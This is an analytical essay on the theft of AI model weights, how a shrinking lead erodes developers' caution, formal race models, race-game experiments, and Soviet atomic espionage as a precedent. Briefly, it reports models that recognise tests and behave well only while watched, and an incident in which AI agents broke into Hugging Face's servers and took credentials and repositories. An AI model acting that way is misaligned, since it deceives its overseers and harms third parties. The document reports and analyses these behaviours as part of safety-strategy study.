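# Stolen AI models, shrinking leads and reckless deployment when alignment is hard

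## What model weights are and why their theft is feared

Weight theft is the copying of an AI model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, without the developer's permission. The thief could be a foreign intelligence service, a rival company, a criminal group or a single employee with the right access. Writers on AI strategy worry about more than the developer's commercial loss. A developer well ahead of its rivals has time to slow down and test a new model before relying on it. Once a rival has the same model, the developer seems to have much more to lose by slowing down. And if nobody yet knows how to make such models reliably do what their developers intend, the theft also gives someone else an unsafe model, with no way to get it back.

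### Training a model and running it

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and converts the result into a prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word). The weights are the multipliers in those layers. They start as random values. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with the text that followed, works out how a small change in each weight would have improved the prediction, and adjusts the weights accordingly. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold whatever the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for rules on releasing models publicly, describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by the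 American research organisation RAND.

Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, requires only the prediction step, so it takes less computation per token than training. By a standard rule of thumb, a model that uses N weights needs about 2N arithmetic operations to produce one token, one multiplication and one addition per weight. Training takes about 6N operations for each token of training text, because computing the corrections takes roughly twice as many operations as making the prediction. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, or 3D times as many as producing one token. If D is ten trillion, the training run takes about as much computation as producing thirty trillion tokens.

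Prices from the period also show that training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites a reported $78 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and an estimate of less than half a cent to run a model for a thousand tokens. At that rate, the training budget would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output, or about 12 trillion words. Training has since become more expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

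A thief skips nearly all of this. RAND lists only two other things that someone with the weights needs, which are computing power for inference and the model's architecture (the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into). Developers find the architecture harder to protect than the weights because an engineer can memorize it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the file. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they run, points out that a competitor can then use, adapt or sell access to the model at negligible extra cost.

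A thief needs chips to run a stolen model, so the value of the theft depends partly on the chips the thief already owns. A handful of servers can answer a few analysts' questions, but keeping a hundred thousand copies at work on AI research takes a very large data centre. The weights also do not include the developer's algorithmic secrets, which are the unpublished methods used to produce them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes these secrets as scattered across source code, documents, experiments and people's memories, so that no single file contains them all, though a short conversation can reveal some of them. A developer that loses its weights but keeps its methods secret may still be first to build the next model.

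### Alignment, and what a lead is for

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. It is a problem because nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line. Training strengthens whatever produces good scores, and a model can score well for the wrong reasons, for instance by learning to give answers that look right to the person or program grading it. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend, either openly or covertly. Covert misalignment is harder to deal with because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which makes reliable testing before deployment harder.

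No one knows how long it would take to align a model much more capable than today's. It might take little more than ordinary product testing. Alignment is hard if it takes much more time and testing than competition allows by default. In that case, a developer's lead, which is the time a rival would need to match its best model, starts to matter for safety.

Suppose the safety work on a model takes eight months. A developer with a twelve-month lead can finish it and still deploy first. A developer with a two-month lead must either deploy a model it does not trust or let a rival deploy first, quite possibly with the same problem unsolved. The incentive to cut safety work for fear of a rival is called race pressure. It applies as much to models that a company uses only internally, say for its own research, as to products.

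The safety argument for guarding a lead is strongest if alignment takes months or a few years. If it takes two weeks, a developer needs almost no lead, and if it takes thirty years, no plausible lead is long enough.

### How well developers guard the weights

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 distinct ways of getting at a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study. They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs. SL2 adds opportunistic professional hackers who spend little effort on any one target. SL3 adds cybercrime syndicates and insiders, SL4 the routine operations of the leading state hacking services, and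 SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable of those services. Even SL5 does not guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for data centres, describes a system that "could plausibly thwart" such operations.

The industry is some way from the top of that scale. According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers have committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. They add that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and that some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years.

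### Aschenbrenner's argument

Concern about stolen models predates ChatGPT. In a 2022 essay, Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim warned that states would hack AI developers to gain a competitive edge. They argued that better security could reduce catastrophic risk by easing the pressure to compete and by keeping advanced AI from careless developers. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case at greater length in a series of essays about the approach of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

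Aschenbrenner pointed out that intelligence services have broken into phones knowing only the number, and into weapons programmes with no connection to the internet. He expected them to make AI developers their first target once governments understand what is at stake. He compared the developers' security with that of an ordinary startup, and thought that without government help even a crash programme to improve it would probably not stop a determined Chinese effort to steal the weights.

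Aschenbrenner thought the theft of a 2024 model would matter little, because GPT-4's weights would have done little for China without the recipe behind them. He most feared the theft of a model able to do AI research by itself, taken just before what he calls an intelligence explosion, a period of accelerating progress in which automated researchers improve their successors. The thief could use the stolen model to develop the next one, and the one after that, without stealing anything again. He concluded that even a country that had been far behind could start its own intelligence explosion, and that the American lead would vanish.

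Aschenbrenner argues that a few months' advantage in superintelligence could decide a military contest, so the Chinese government might well rush ahead and skip the precautions that a responsible American project would hope to take. The United States would then have to rush as well. In his view, a lead of one to two years leaves a reasonable margin for getting safety right, while a lead of one to two months leaves none. With the longer lead, he suggests, a government could spend an extra six months on alignment research during the intelligence explosion, turn its AI systems to defence after somebody invents a new weapon of mass destruction, or give human decision-makers time to think. This is also his answer to people who expect the United States to stay slightly ahead whatever leaks, since a country that finishes first by six weeks has still run the risk that comes with rushing.

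He names Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups as possible thieves alongside China. Weaker security would put the same models within their reach.

He also responds to the objection that strict security slows research. He grants that a 10% slowdown could hurt a single company against its rivals, but he thinks the country as a whole is clearly better off if its researchers work at 90% of full speed and keep their results than if they work at full speed and everybody gets the results. He wants the security work to begin early, because protection against a state takes years to build and the models worth stealing might arrive first.

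The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the lead would be long enough. Aschenbrenner gives no calculation to show that one to two years would suffice, and the six months of extra research illustrates how the time might be used without estimating what alignment requires. He also treats American developers as if they were a single holder of the lead. A company whose nearest rival is another American company three months behind is already under race pressure, and keeping its weights out of China relieves only part of that pressure. Still, the central claim remains current. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage and make racing worse, and that a thief could strip out the safeguards and pass the model on.

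### Four links and a premise

Underneath the geopolitics, the argument consists of four claims, and each can fail separately.

1. Theft transfers capability. With the file, enough chips and competent engineers, the thief can do roughly what the holder (the developer with the right to the model) can do with it. A thief short of chips gets less.

2. The lead shrinks. How far depends on what the thief had before. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models, which anyone may download, so even a thief with no model of its own would have gained less than a year by stealing one. The holder can also open the gap again if its next model arrives before the thief has built on the stolen one.

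3. A smaller lead makes both sides less careful. The holder cuts testing for fear of being overtaken, and the thief does so because it now has a chance of winning. For the holder, this works only if it knows or suspects that a theft has happened. A developer unaware that its weights are gone feels no new pressure.

4. More parties hold a model that nobody has aligned. Whatever monitoring the holder runs on its own servers stays behind when the file leaves. Numbers alone add risk here: if every party with the model has an independent 10% chance of deploying it recklessly, the chance that at least one does so is 10% with one party, 19% with two and 34% with four.

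The premise that the rightful holder is more careful than the likely thieves is separate from these claims and often left unstated. Aschenbrenner relies on it when he contrasts a responsible American project with a Chinese one that skips precautions. Bengio and colleagues give a reason to believe it about malicious actors, who would not face the reputational, legal and commercial constraints that push established companies towards safe deployment.

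If the holder is more careful than the thief, theft adds more risk than a second, equally careful developer would. If each had a 10% chance of deploying recklessly, the chance that at least one would do so is 19%, but it rises to 37% if the thief's chance is 30%. The premise also matters to the value of the holder's lead, because losing a lead reduces safety only if the holder would have spent some of that time on safety. If the premise is false, another party with the model still adds risk, but much of the case for protecting one particular developer's head start is lost. Whether the premise is true may depend a good deal on who the thief is.

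### The record of confirmed thefts

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. That count depends on whether one includes leaks and smaller cases. RAND had already noted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a developer permanently lost control of one of the most capable models of its time: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. A post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, reproduces a takedown notice over leaked model files from NovelAI, a small commercial service. If an intruder took those files, that would be an earlier case of theft, though of a model far from the frontier.

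The closest thing to a confirmed theft since then came in October 2026. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, suffered two breaches that month, one through misused internal credentials and one through an outside cloud provider. On 9 November it confirmed that the intruders had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, specifies that the incomplete models were unfinished weights belonging to a few customers. The attackers seem to have wanted access to AI services rather than weights. 杨 describes a criminal group that steals such access to resell it, and Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, also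 reports a financial motive.

In July 2026, OpenAI's own models, acting as AI agents, broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they reached production credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They did not take model weights.

The December 2025 statement therefore needs a qualification a year later. Criminals have accessed some unfinished weights held by a service provider, but no developer of a frontier model has publicly confirmed losing a finished model to an intruder. The lack of a confirmed case is fairly weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a state that had obtained a leading model would have little reason to announce it. Even Fireworks, which was already investigating, reported no sign of access to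 model data in its first bulletin in early October, and took another month to disclose that someone had accessed it.

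## A model of two racing teams: how a smaller lead reduces caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a standard mathematical model of the idea that a shrinking lead makes developers less careful. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can get ahead by skimping on safety. The paper calculates how careful each team would choose to be. It does not consider stolen models, but a theft can be treated in its model as a sudden fall in the leader's advantage.

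### Capability, safety and enmity

Each team in the model has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because only the winner deploys anything.

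Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

A team that goes from full precautions to none raises its score by 1, so a capability lead of 1 is worth as much as dropping every precaution. If full precautions would delay a team by ten months, a lead of 0.6 corresponds to six months and a lead of 0.1 to one month.

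The teams' caution depends on what they know about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three cases. With no information, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability, and with public information, every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The public-information case is the closest to a theft that both sides know about.

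### How the lead limits the leader's safety

Take two teams with public information, and let Δ be the leader's capability minus the laggard's. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by setting its own safety slightly below s − Δ. The laggard would then win and succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard is indifferent when

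s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1, because a higher level would let the laggard overtake it and a lower one would add risk for no benefit. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for the top team.

When enmity is at its highest, e = 1, the formula reduces to s = Δ, so the leader's safety level equals its lead. If Δ is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. If a theft shrinks Δ to 0.1, the leader still wins the race, but only by lowering its safety level to 0.1, which raises the risk to 90%.

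Lower enmity helps but does not remove the effect. With e = 0.5, the same theft lowers the leader's safety level from 1 to 0.2 and raises the risk from zero to 80%.

Under this formula, a lead matters most when alignment takes months or a few years. Suppose e = 1 and a theft reduces a six-month lead to one month. The risk stays at zero if full precautions take two weeks, rises from 40% to 90% if they take ten months, and goes from about 98.3% to 99.7% if they take thirty years.

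These figures assume that every month of precautions removes the same amount of risk. If most of the benefit came in the first month, a one-month lead would be worth far more than the model implies. If the precautions worked only once complete, a six-month lead would be worth little more than a one-month lead.

### More teams and more information

To compare the three information conditions, Armstrong and colleagues gave each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners in deciding who wins. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1.

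| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams always increase the danger in the no-information and public-information conditions. With public information, this is because the second-best of five teams is likely to be closer to the best than the second-best of two would be. With private information, extra teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. A theft by a group that had no model of its own adds a team to the race, whereas a theft by an established rival mainly reduces Δ.

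More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when nobody knows any team's capability. A leader may carry on as before unless it learns that a rival is close behind, which gives it a reason to hurry.

The same reasoning applies when the holder does not notice the theft. Suppose again that e = 1 and that the theft cuts Δ from 0.6 to 0.1. The holder keeps its safety level at 0.6, which suited the old lead. A thief that knows this can win with a safety level just under 0.5, so the risk is about 50%, compared with 90% when both sides know about the theft. Ignorance is safer in this example, but only because a holder that discovers a theft in this model can respond only by lowering its safety level.

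### Luck, patience and the loser's model

In the 2013 model, the team with the better score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a parameter called decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.1 better than its rival's wins about 62% of the time when decisiveness is 5, and 99% of the time when it is 50. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches Δ/e, the same level as in the 2013 model.

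Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a team can then greatly improve its chance of winning by giving up a little safety. They also qualified the earlier finding about information. In their worked example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, public information does more good by showing laggards that they are too far behind to compete than harm by showing close rivals how close they are. If chance plays a large part in AI research, the jump from 40% to 90% overstates the effect of a theft.

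Two of their extensions instead lead to less caution. In the first, the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster. Each state's caution still slows that state down, but part of the benefit now goes to its rival, so both choose less of it. A theft makes this case more likely, since it leaves the loser of the race with a working model. In the second, some states mind a disaster less than others. Those states take more risk, and a more cautious state racing against one of them lowers its own safety in response.

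Closing a gap can also make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can wait and learn more about a risky technology before using it. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the technology only after catching up, so catching up adds danger. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on the technology while still behind, because it has little other chance of winning. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the laggard can compete without gambling.

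This is the best theoretical reason to doubt that theft always makes a race more dangerous, but it applies only partly to stolen weights. In this model, a team catches up by understanding the technology better, and that understanding makes the technology safer to use. A thief gains the AI model's abilities without necessarily learning how the holder tested it or what went wrong during its development.

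All of these models treat safety mainly as something a competitor gives up to go faster. Speed may also make safety work itself harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that researchers can use each generation of AI to help with safety work. If racing competitors replace each generation twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to learn from it, even if nobody cuts the safety budget.

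### Experiments with people and language models

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers evidence on whether people behave as the models assume. It had pairs of online participants play competing technology companies, and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

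The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback depended on how often that player had chosen the unsafe option, and could reach 10%, 60% or 90% in different groups.

The preregistered hypotheses failed. People took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. Among players who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80 to 90% higher if their opponent had just made one.

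The evidence on race position is weaker. After both players had chosen the safe option, a player further ahead was less likely to take a risk, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to take a risk.

The experiment therefore gives some evidence that losing a lead makes people less careful, and stronger evidence that recklessness spreads from one competitor to another. A thief's conduct after a theft might affect the original holder's caution more than the theft itself. However, the setback in this game hurt only the winner, while the feared AI disaster would hurt everyone.

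Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when last (33%) than when leading (20%), but this pattern reversed when it was told to play a more risk-tolerant executive.

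It is unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate check, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. These results show that AI systems' choices in such a game vary with the model and the prompt, but the results are poor evidence of how a developer or government would respond to a theft.

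### Adding up the risk after a theft

The race models are mostly about how careful the winner will be. After a theft, both parties have an AI model they can use, so the total risk also depends on whether both deploy it. The numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose a holder with a secure lead has a 20% risk of causing a disaster. After a theft, the holder hurries and its risk rises to 40%, while the thief, who is less careful, has a risk of 60%. If both deploy and their failures are independent, the probability that neither causes a disaster is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the total risk is 76%. If only the first to finish deploys, and each is equally likely to be first, the risk is the average of 40% and 60%, or 50%.

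The table repeats the calculation for easier and harder versions of alignment. In the "equally careful" columns, the thief's risk is the same as the holder's after the theft.

| Alignment | Holder alone | After theft: holder, thief | Both deploy | One deploys | Both deploy, equally careful | One deploys, equally careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 2%, 3% | 5% | 2.5% | 4% | 2% |
| Hard | 20% | 40%, 60% | 76% | 50% | 64% | 40% |
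| Nearly hopeless | 95% | 97%, 99% | 99.97% | 98% | 99.9% | 97% |

Theft does the most damage in the hard case, where it adds 30 percentage points to the risk if one party deploys and 56 if both do. It adds only a few points when alignment is easy, because even a hasty developer will probably succeed, or when alignment is nearly hopeless, because even a careful one will probably fail.

Most of the increase in risk comes from the holder's own haste and from the second deployment, rather than from the thief being less careful than the holder. With equally careful parties, the risk in the hard case still rises from 20% to 40% if one deploys, or 64% if both do. But if the holder would have run a 40% risk even with its lead intact, and only one party deploys, the theft adds no risk unless the thief is less careful.

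The 76% figure is probably too high, because the holder and the thief are running copies of the same model. A hidden flaw that would cause a disaster in the holder's hands would probably cause one in the thief's too. In the extreme case where the thief would have a disaster whenever the holder would, the total risk is 60%, the same as the thief's own risk.

A theft could also lower the total risk. Suppose the thief is more careful, with a risk of 5%, while the holder's risk stays at 20%. If only one of them deploys, and each is equally likely to be the one, the average risk falls to 12.5%. If both deploy, the total risk rises to 24%, so a careful thief lowers the risk only by deploying instead of the holder.

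The work of Stafford and colleagues implies that theft could also lower the total risk. For example, before the theft, the holder might have a risk of 20% while a desperate rival is about to deploy its own badly understood model with a risk of 65%, which makes the total 72%. If the rival instead deploys the holder's better-tested model after stealing it, with a risk of 40%, and the holder's risk rises to 30%, the total falls to 58%. Theft can lower the total in this way only if the rival was about to deploy something dangerous anyway and the stolen model is safer in the rival's hands than the rival's own model.

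The calculation so far has assumed that the holder deploys its model with or without a theft. Suppose instead that the holder decides not to deploy the model because tests show it is unsafe. The risk before the theft is then close to zero, at least until a rival builds something similar. If the thief deploys the model and the holder still does not, the theft raises the risk from near zero to 60% in the hard case and to 99% in the nearly hopeless case. Theft therefore adds the most risk when alignment is nearly hopeless and the holder would have realised this and stopped, but it adds very little in that case if the holder would have deployed the model anyway.

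Theory gives some reason to think that a holder might stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose work becomes dangerous once their technology gets ahead of a steadily rising level of safety knowledge. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and the firms can sustain restraint out of self-interest. In between, either can happen. Under restraint, a leading firm advances to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up.

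A theft would let the rival catch up at once. In this equilibrium, two equally advanced firms both pause if they are not too far beyond the safe level, but both race if they are further beyond it. A theft could therefore lead to either outcome, depending on how far the stolen model was ahead of safety knowledge. The result assumes that both firms know how dangerous the technology is and would lose equally from a disaster, but a thief may be wrong about the danger or care less about it.

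### Does strong security encourage racing?

In *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, Jordan suspects that each step towards better protection of model weights makes racing more appealing. If anyone could steal a trained model, nobody would have much reason to spend a fortune on being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can). If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build it could dominate the others, so all of them would have a strong reason to race. The real world is somewhere between these extremes, and better security moves it closer to the second.

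An economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives this argument some formal support. In the model, three laboratories decide how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. They compete for a commercial prize but share the risk of catastrophe. In the main scenario, which assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the race to AI that surpasses human experts takes 18 months. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the race would take 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12%. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the laboratories' joint payoff, it would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%.

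Gan then considered what would happen if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately. No laboratory could get ahead of the others by racing, and each would bear the full risk created by its own research, so all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule.

Stealing weights is far from perfect sharing. Gan notes that the benefit of sharing weakens if publication is delayed, if laboratories keep some research private, or if foreign rivals can use what the laboratories publish. All of these conditions would normally hold after a theft. The thief gets the model later than the holder, keeps its own work secret, and may well be a foreign rival, while other competitors get nothing.

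The 2013 formula, s = Δ/e, gives a rough way to compare the two effects on the safety level, s. If teams expect rivals to copy a successful model, losing is less painful, which lowers enmity, e, and makes the leader more careful. A theft during the race shrinks the lead, Δ, and makes the leader less careful. The leader becomes more careful overall only if e falls by a larger proportion than Δ. If theft cuts the lead from 0.6 to 0.1, enmity would have to fall from 1 to about 0.17 to keep the safety level where it was.

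The fear of theft probably does not have such a large effect. Developers already spend heavily on models that the best state hackers might be able to steal, so weak security has not discouraged them much so far. Competitors may also overlook the risk of theft, in which case it would not make them race less. In the role-playing exercises described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events, yet it often surprised players near the end.

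A developer that expects to have its model to itself for only a few months before it is stolen could rush to use it while the advantage lasts. Good security lets a developer that finds its model unsafe leave it unused without a thief getting it. If alignment is hard, this is probably the best reply to Jordan's argument. Security may increase the incentive to reach a dangerous model first, but without it, a thief could deploy a model that its developer had decided not to use.

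Secrecy can still do harm that the reply does not address. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A developer that secures its weights and also conceals what its models can do may therefore worsen the race. It can avoid this by keeping the weights secure while letting rivals or outside inspectors see how capable its models are.

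## Soviet atomic espionage: what a stolen lead was worth

Only the United States had atomic bombs from July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Spies at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs during the war, had passed the design to Moscow. Archives on both sides have since opened, so historians can estimate how much time the theft saved and trace how the United States responded when it discovered that its lead was gone.

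### What the spies passed on

The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium for bombs, then spent the next two years at Los Alamos. As a senior theorist, he could attend meetings across the laboratory (Carr, *Oscar Seborer*, 2020). The other spies knew less. Theodore Hall was a physicist who joined Los Alamos at 18. David Greenglass, an army machinist, described the moulds for the bomb's explosive charges. Oscar Seborer, an army technician whom historians identified only in 2019, worked on the firing circuits, though nobody has established what he handed over.

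Fuchs and Hall separately warned Moscow that the simplest atomic bomb design, which fires one piece of uranium into another like a gun, would not work with plutonium. Some plutonium atoms split spontaneously, so the bomb would go off too early and fizzle. A plutonium bomb needs implosion, in which explosives arranged around the plutonium squeeze it from all sides. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to experiment on, so without the warning they might have discovered the problem only after building reactors to make some.

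Historians differ on how detailed the stolen material was. Princeton historian Michael Gordin said in a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council that the documents gave the basic idea of implosion without scales or formulas. Stanford historian David Holloway thinks Fuchs supplied a rather detailed description of the bomb. *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article about Holloway's book, mentions a sketch with important dimensions.

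### From the design to a bomb

The Soviet Union made little use of its first stolen atomic secrets. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but German troops were advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. The Soviet bomb project was still essentially laboratory work in May 1945, according to the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Stalin made it the country's first priority only on 20 August, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima.

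Beria let very few people see the stolen papers. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, passed on what he learned as suggestions for research, which gave him a reputation for remarkable intuition. Beria also set up parallel laboratories to check the information. The scientists could have tried their own design, but they chose the American one because they were under pressure to work quickly.

The Soviets still needed plutonium. In August 1945 their government did not know where it would get enough uranium for its reactors. Soviet investigators had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov reckoned saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Later, a fault shut the first plutonium-producing reactor for a year. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. Kurchatov had originally promised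 a bomb in 1947, so to the Soviets the 1949 test was late.

### How much time espionage saved

According to Carnegie Quarterly, Holloway estimates in his book that without espionage the Soviet Union would have built its first bomb in 1951 or 1952, so the spies saved it between one and a half and three years. He thinks the Soviets would have built a bomb anyway because their physicists were so advanced, which also allowed them to make good use of the stolen information. In 1941, two Soviet physicists had already calculated that a bomb would need only about ten kilograms of the right kind of uranium.

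Gordin believes the spies saved less time. He told the Carnegie Council that the Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb "in not much longer" without them. Much of the information it needed was in the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project that the American government published in August 1945. The report described the kinds of plant required and the order of the work, and the Soviet authorities translated and widely distributed it. Gordin also thinks uranium was the bottleneck. If the uranium supply set the date of the test, finishing the design sooner would not have brought the test forward.

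Other estimates mostly fall between these two. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff report for the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, puts the gain at 18 months or more. It counts Fuchs's knowledge of gaseous diffusion as a major loss, but this knowledge cannot have brought the 1949 test forward, because the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, puts the gain at a year or two.

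Espionage seems most likely to have saved the Soviets one to two years. Their trouble with reactors and uranium supports Gordin, but they would have lost time if they had prepared a gun-type plutonium bomb and then learned that the design could not work. The Soviet test came about four years after the first American one. On that estimate, the gap would have been five or six years without espionage, so the theft removed between a fifth and a third of the American lead.

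The plutonium bomb had been worth copying because the Americans had shown that it worked, but stolen information could also waste time. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon in which an atomic bomb sets off nuclear fusion. Holloway describes how the Soviet leadership then set up two groups to study such a weapon and gave the intelligence to only one of them. The other group included Andrei Sakharov, whose own design became the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in 1953. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) reports from Russian archival research that Soviet scientists kept working in vain on the design Fuchs had supplied until early 1954.

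### What Washington had expected

American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb ranged from two years to never. The table lists some of those collected in Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, probably near the end |
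| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA's predecessor office of analysts | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| CIA | 24 August 1949, five days before the test | The same |

The CIA's most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, mid-1953, was almost four years too late. Espionage explains only part of the error, since Holloway estimates that the Soviets would have built a bomb before then even without spies.

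The larger mistake was overestimating the Soviet uranium shortage. Groves had secured 97% of the world's known supply, and Steury found that analysts believed the shortage would offset whatever Moscow had gained from spies or German scientists. They trusted pre-war geological surveys over good evidence to the contrary. In 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The only plausible use for so much was extracting uranium metal, and the amount implied production of up to 60 tons of metal a month.

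Gordin adds that Groves was right about what would slow the Soviet programme, but did not account for Stalin's ability to force an impoverished country to put the bomb first. The end of the monopoly was therefore a much bigger shock than losing one or two years alone would have been.

### The American response

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific, and on 23 September President Truman announced that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government had meant to keep the test secret because, Burr explains, it did not want to give the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work.

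The announcement revived an argument about the hydrogen bomb. The scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed developing it. Supporters, including the physicist Edward Teller, replied that the Soviet Union had built an atomic bomb so early that it might already be ahead on the hydrogen bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue.

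Fuchs signed a confession in London four days before Truman's January decision on the hydrogen bomb. Holloway concludes that the confession came too late to affect that decision, but that supporters of the bomb then used it to argue for urgency. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, leave open whether it affected the January decision, but are sure that it influenced a second decision six weeks later, in which Truman approved an all-out programme.

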